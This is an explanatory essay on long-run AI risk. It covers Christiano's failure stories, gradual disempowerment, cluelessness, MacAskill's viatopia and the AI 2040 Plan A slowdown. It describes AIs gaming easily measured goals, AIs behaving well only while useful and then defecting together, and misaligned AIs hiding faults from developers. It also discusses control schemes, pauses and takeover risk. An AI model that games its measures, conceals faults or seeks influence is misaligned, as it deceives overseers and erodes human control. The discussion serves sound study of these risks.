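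Suppose a city has 2,000 burglaries a year, victims report half of them, and the police use an AI to bring reports down from 1,000 to 500. The AI might find patrols that prevent half of the burglaries. If the easy gains from patrols are already gone, it might instead find that longer forms and discouraging replies reduce the reporting rate to 25%, which also brings reports down to 500 but leaves the number of burglaries unchanged. This could happen without anyone at the police department wanting it, because they would see what looks like a good result and reward it.

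At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to get harder as the systems become more complicated, since people would need AIs to help find the faults and would judge that help by measures too. A country that stopped to fix the problem might fall behind its rivals. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because looking prosperous is one of the easiest goals to measure. Christiano also describes a more abrupt failure. Training might produce AIs that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that is useful to them. A war or some other crisis could then lead many of them to stop behaving well at once.

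Christiano's slow story depends on AIs remaining better at pursuing easily measured goals than vague ones. Kapoor and his co-authors see such a gap today, but it might close. People might pay for an AI that was good at explaining the likely effects of a policy, and it could help them resist persuasion. Christiano argues convincingly that AIs will get good at pursuing easily measured goals first, but less convincingly that they will never become as good at pursuing vague ones.

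*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, extends this worry to whole institutions. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because all three need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea survives only if people pass it on. As AIs take over these roles, institutions could keep growing while responding less and less to what people want, even if no AI plans a takeover.

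The three systems also affect one another. Companies that run mostly on AI labour could use their profits to get laws that suit them. A government that taxed those companies instead of wages would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. AIs that wrote most of the news, entertainment and personal advice might make the change seem natural, so voters and customers would resist it less and companies could automate further.

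Suppose automation alone reduces people's influence over each system by 2% a year. They would keep 90% of it after five years and 55% after thirty. If the feedback also raises the yearly loss by one percentage point for every ten percentage points of influence already lost, they would keep 88% after five years, a difference hardly anyone could notice, and 14% after thirty. These figures are only an illustration, since no one has a good measure of human influence, but they show how a decline could speed up without obviously beginning in any one year.

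A serious criticism of this argument is that losing a job is not the same as losing control. Retired people do no paid work, yet democratic governments court them because they vote and own property. If AIs are aligned with the people they work for, shareholders and voters could ask their AIs whether human influence was declining and what to do about it, and get honest, very capable help. Kulveit and his co-authors then have to explain why people with such advisers would let their influence decline.

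One answer is that each company or country might lose out by holding back alone, however well its advisers understood the trend. Another is that the rights of retired people depend on institutions that working people still staff and defend. The evidence from oil-producing countries is mixed. Many governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the state comes to need taxpayers less. It is less reassuring about a change that would affect every country within a few decades and would also replace soldiers and officials.

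The criticism does show that two problems are easy to confuse. If people see their influence shrinking but cannot agree to stop it, their problem is coordination, and better information would not solve it. The fourth premise fits better where people see the change and don't mind it. They would compare their lives with the recent past and find themselves richer and healthier each year, with an AI handling one more tedious decision. Whether that future was bad would depend on how the institutions treated people who could no longer correct them.

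### What an outsider could check

A subtle flaw can still be detectable. Armstrong's inspectors look once, from outside, at a design that may exist only because it passes their inspection, whereas people who live in a society see it for years, from many positions, and ask questions that nobody anticipated. Users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although it had passed OpenAI's tests. If five observers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find it, but that advantage disappears if all five get their information from the same AI.

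It therefore makes sense to look at the conditions under which people approve of their society, as well as how many do. In each of two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, 95% of people say they are content.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Can people leave? | Some leave every year, and about half of them come back | Those who leave lose their savings and medical records, so almost nobody goes |
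| Can they dissent? | Critics keep their jobs and sometimes win elections | Criticism is legal, but the AI that selects what people read rarely shows it to them |
| Can they get independent information? | Foreign researchers and rival AIs can examine the public records | One AI supplies the news, the official statistics and the opinion polls |
| Can they reverse decisions? | Voters have undone two major laws in ten years | The same AI runs most services, and no one knows how to replace it |

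Belmar has no secret police, and a visitor who saw only the polls would think the two countries equally successful. Contentment in Belmar is poor evidence that life there is good, because the polls would look the same if people were happy only because they never heard otherwise. A natural next test would be to let a few thousand of them leave without penalty, use other sources of news for a year, and then say what they thought.

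Emigration has shown before that a government's claims of public support were false. In 1950 the East German government announced that more than 99% of voters had backed its list of candidates, but roughly three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall was built in 1961. East Germany's failings were easy to recognize because its oppression was open and people could compare it with a richer country next door that spoke the same language. If every country had the same flaw, migration would not reveal it, even if people could move freely.

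The same questions apply to the companies that build AI. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so their information was not independent. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so in this case their dissent stayed in the review. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators more access.

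A society can fail these checks and still be good, so a failure is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the society is bad. For example, the first settlers on another planet might be unable to leave for a century only because they have no ship.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence of a good future than it seems if they cover only some of those affected. Suppose Arden's wealth comes from trillions of digital minds, which their owners copy, alter and delete as they please, and many of these minds suffer. Arden's citizens could emigrate, protest, read the evidence and change the law, but they do none of this for the digital minds' sake because almost all of them believe the minds feel nothing. Arden still does as well on all four questions as it did before.

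Asking the questions on behalf of the digital minds would reveal part of the problem, because they cannot leave, they have no vote, and their owners control what they know. But people would ask these questions only if they already took seriously the possibility that digital minds suffer. Even then, a mind that its makers designed to want only its work would stay when free to leave, just like the contented settlers.

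Some mistakes would go unnoticed even if everyone who existed had a say. For example, a civilisation might choose the wrong population size, which some moral views count as an enormous loss. Its inhabitants could all be well informed and free to leave, and none would have a personal grievance that could reveal the mistake.

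## Choosing well when small causes have unpredictable effects

If nobody would notice a mistake afterwards, people have to avoid it in advance, which is harder if small differences can have large effects. If one clause in a treaty could change the next billion years, the person drafting it may have no idea which wording is better.

### Effects that cancel in expectation

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used a similar worry to argue against consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. He argued that a moral theory has to be able to guide us, and that consequentialism can't because we don't know the long-term results of anything we do. Most other moral theories face a version of this problem, since results carry some weight in them too.

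The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) why the unseen results are too large to ignore. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. You both get home slightly later, other people's journeys change by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive different children as a result. Everything those children do is then partly a result of your help. These effects do not fade over time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. If a million later effects each made the world one unit better or worse at random, their total would typically be about 800 units away from zero. If the help itself is worth one unit, the chance that helping makes the world better overall is only about 50.04%.

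Greaves thinks you should still help. For every way stopping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally likely way walking on might do so. The unseen effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice, and helping is still worth one unit more. Lenman objected that this argument treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring one over another, which can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, you could put the chance that it is red at a half, because it is either red or not, or at a tenth, because there are ten possible colours. Greaves replies that a restricted version of the rule is clearly reasonable for choices like helping the old woman.

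Lenman also thought that one visible benefit would be a drop in the ocean beside the unseen effects. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post with the same title as Lenman's paper, Chappell replies that a reason to act depends on the size of the visible benefit, however large the unseen effects are. Chappell agrees that the unseen effects matter. If opening a box would either cause or prevent a future holocaust, you should badly want to know which, even though your ignorance gives you no reason to open it or leave it shut.

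Some small choices in AI development have unpredictable effects. Random seeds affected how badly some models behaved after training on insecure code, but an engineer has no reason beforehand to prefer one seed. The engineer can use any seed, and may later find a reason through testing to keep one model and discard another.

### When there are strong reasons on both sides

Greaves sees a more serious problem in "complex" cluelessness, where a choice has systematic effects that point in different directions. A commenter on Chappell's post gives the example of saving a child, which affects farmed animals, wild animals, economic growth and the climate. We have reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, so we can't assume they cancel out, but we don't know how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex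 cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

A law could require AI companies to publish how they train their models. Choosing whether to sign it on a Tuesday or a Wednesday is a simple case, but deciding whether to pass it is a complex one. Publication would help outsiders find faults and secret loyalties in the models, and it would let smaller companies catch up, so that no single company could dominate. It would also give the best methods to careless companies and hostile governments, which could leave less time to make AI safe.

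Suppose the law would reduce the chance of permanent rule by a small group by 5 percentage points. Experts think it would also raise the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by between 2 and 10 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the law is worth passing only if the increase is below 5 points. The ordinary average of 2 and 10 is 6, which counts against the law. The geometric mean, a reasonable choice when people are unsure of a quantity's order of magnitude, is about 4.5, which counts in favour.

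Chappell suggests treating this as one more uncertainty, making a best estimate and acting on it. The commenter answers that sometimes no single estimate is more justified than the others. That seems right about this law, but legislators still have to vote, and rejecting the law has consequences too. They could also look for a version whose merits depend less on the disputed number. If companies published their methods after a six-month delay, the law might still give a 4-point reduction in the risk of rule by a few while raising the risk of AI takeover by only 1 to 3 points, in which case any average of the estimates would favour it.

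### Lasting effects and predictable effects

A related objection applies to MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which makes a good case that some events this century could have effects that last as long as extinction would. This helps people choose only if they can also predict whether those effects will be good. Ending aging might let dictators stay in office indefinitely, or it might let people live for ten thousand years and become much wiser. A treaty on space might prevent a scramble for resources, or it might block a better treaty that superintelligent advisers would have helped to write.

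MacAskill's case has a partial answer to this, because whatever makes an effect last can also make it predictable. The effects of helping the old woman could go in any direction because nothing constrains them. By contrast, an AGI built to enforce a ban on owning digital minds would still be enforcing it in a million years, if it worked. Supporters of the ban would need good reason to think it would still be right then, but they would not have to predict every event in between.

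This answer works best for rules with a clear purpose. It is little help with changes such as longer life, which have no built-in direction. It also leaves out side effects, since an AGI able to enforce one ban could also enforce others. MacAskill himself expects many of the proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* to turn out to be misguided or even harmful. This uncertainty is a reason to look for strategies that help even when people can't tell which future is best.

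### Keeping options open

Suppose people have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two permanent rules for digital minds today, and an 80% chance after fifty years of thought. If the wrong rule is worth nothing, waiting is better as long as it loses less than a quarter of the value at stake. It mainly protects against a moral mistake that almost everyone currently shares.

MacAskill would apply this to space. He suggests that new laws or treaties could require international agreement for any claim to resources outside the solar system. Negotiators might accept this without much resistance, since most of them think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. He also suggests restrictions that take effect only if an intelligence explosion starts, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

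But postponing a decision doesn't stop other things from changing. If a government put off deciding about digital minds, the economy could come to depend on owning them, and a later ban would be far more expensive.

**Temporary commitments** avoid some of this delay by letting people act now and reconsider later. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill's more practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill favours the same approach to rights for AIs and the use of space, where he thinks people do not yet know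 enough to decide well.

Expiry dates remove good laws as well as bad ones. A law that needs renewal every 20 years, with a 90% chance each time, has only a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. Its likely expiry would be good if the law allowed people to own digital minds, but bad if it protected those minds, particularly if their owners had grown richer since the last vote. Twenty years could also be a long time for AIs that think much faster than people. MacAskill suggests that some laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

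### Dispersed power and viatopia

Dividing power protects the future from one person's values. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill says that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and would be less likely to reflect well without equals to argue with. If a government project builds superintelligence, he would prefer that it be run by a coalition of democracies rather than the United States alone. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance of all five becoming dictatorships would be about 1 in 3,000. The real chance would be higher, because the same AI technology could weaken all of them.

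Such a coalition might also have to shut down its competitors to stay safe and keep its lead, which would concentrate power in a new way. MacAskill acknowledges "a huge tension" here. Spreading power more widely would avoid that problem but bring back competition. Every country might then allow cheap digital workers without rights, because any country that protected them would fall behind.

MacAskill's broader goal is "viatopia", a state from which society can reach a very good future without deciding in advance what that future is. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims directly at an ideal, and "protopianism", which fixes obvious problems one at a time. Philosophers' utopias soon come to look like dystopias, and a society that fixes only obvious problems might miss a threat to its survival. He compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which established a way of making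 decisions and left room for experiment.

The convention also shows how a decision-making process can go wrong. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and enslaved people had no part in the debate. A viatopia that excluded digital minds from its discussions could debate for centuries without considering the main objection to its way of life.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals, raises other difficulties. It is unclear who would decide that society had reflected long enough, or what would stop a way station from becoming permanent by accident. Making civilisation safe enough for a long reflection might also require irreversible decisions about AI and world government, which are among the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first.

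The survey finds that most positive visions, including those based on abundance, freedom to leave, or bargains with AIs, describe a stable state but offer little detail on how to reach it. Yet during the transition, AIs start to automate AI research, institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and nobody has settled who will hold power. Knowing that viatopia was the goal would do little to help a president decide whether to let a company train its next model.

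### A worked proposal: *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes such a transition year by year. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, and the group calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

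Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the "verified slowdown" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries involved don't have to trust each other. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors from both countries can follow every new chip from the factory. Officials find older chips by looking for huge data centres and checking sales records, which would locate 98.5% of them by the plan's estimate. The chips then go to licensed data centres where each country can check the other's activity. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together, and in the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts.

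Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) why this could take years. A misaligned AI might hide its faults, so developers can't rely on fixing the ones they see. He expects they will have to stop several times and perhaps restart some training with a different design. He doubts people alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, each thinking at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue.

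The extra time is also meant to correct an unequal distribution of power. Companies would have to publish their research, including the values they train into their AIs, and other companies and countries could catch up. The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects this objection.

Plan A's authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like it, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. A reply under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently from the team, estimates about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected by then. Going slowly therefore has risks too, since arms-control agreements often break down and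 hidden projects have longer to make progress.

If the deal collapsed, the world might be in more danger than before. Tom Davidson calls this *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal holds back software from about 2030, but the world's computing power grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter objects that some experiments take time no matter how many computers are available, so the last figure is probably too short, but the danger would still grow.

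Plan A would make the build-up reversible. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the other cheated. Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out this threat, because they would also have to destroy factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy. He suggests that reliable AIs could bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could cause enormous damage before anyone could intervene.

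He leans towards limiting computing power first and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less to race with if the deal failed, but the resulting AIs might reason in ways that people can't read, and new software could leak to secret projects. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he thinks the people who proposed the plan aren't sure either.

### Avoiding one bad outcome and reaching another

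In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Limiting advanced models to governments and trusted users might prevent terrorists from making a bioweapon, but would give those users more power over everyone else. Wide access spreads that power and lets more people watch for abuses, but also gives dangerous people better tools.

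One of his scenarios shows how this could go wrong. People blame AI for job losses, data centre construction slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, the US government stops the general release of new models. The best AIs then work only on national security and AI research. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. Restricting the models is an understandable response to the attack, but it also makes each country more afraid of what the other might be hiding.

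Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, has similar doubts about pauses. He is fairly convinced by the argument that a pause would give safety research time to catch up. But he worries that society might waste the extra time, that companies might race to win customers before the pause ended, and that the leading laboratories might keep their lead permanently, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. Very intrusive inspections could also concentrate power. He still thinks governments should consider a verified pause, and he was "pleasantly surprised" that Plan A includes open research and wide access to AI.

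It is uncertain whether those features would survive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that it has no agreed procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode, the American and Chinese leaders argue over a risky training method until they reach a bargain. The critique also warns that governments could monitor almost all use of AI. The plan would allow up to 100,000 chips' worth of computing with a firm promise not to store users' conversations, and up to 100 billion chips' worth without that promise. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work if a much larger share of computing were private, and that rival plans would probably make surveillance worse.

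A commenter on the critique argues more generally that any plan for controlling AI while spreading power has a variant that differs only in concentrating power in the people who carry it out, and that those people will prefer the variant. This may be too pessimistic, because courts, voters and rival governments can sometimes insist on limits. But removing the privacy rules from Plan A would change little in its description and could lead to a very different society.

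The plan's final step would be particularly hard to reverse. Around 2040, once people are confident that AIs are aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. This could prevent a coup or a nuclear war, but Barak is wary of any plan that gives more control to a supposedly good AI. If alignment tests had missed a slight fault, people would have given up some of their power to correct it.

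The pause before that step could also create a problem for digital minds. The pause depends on up to billions of expert-level AIs that work under constant watch in sealed data centres. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the wealth that AIs produce pays for a generous income for everyone. If those AIs have experiences, the country is living on the work of minds it keeps confined. The pause would give researchers more time to find out whether they do, but by then people who voted to free the AIs might be cutting their own incomes.
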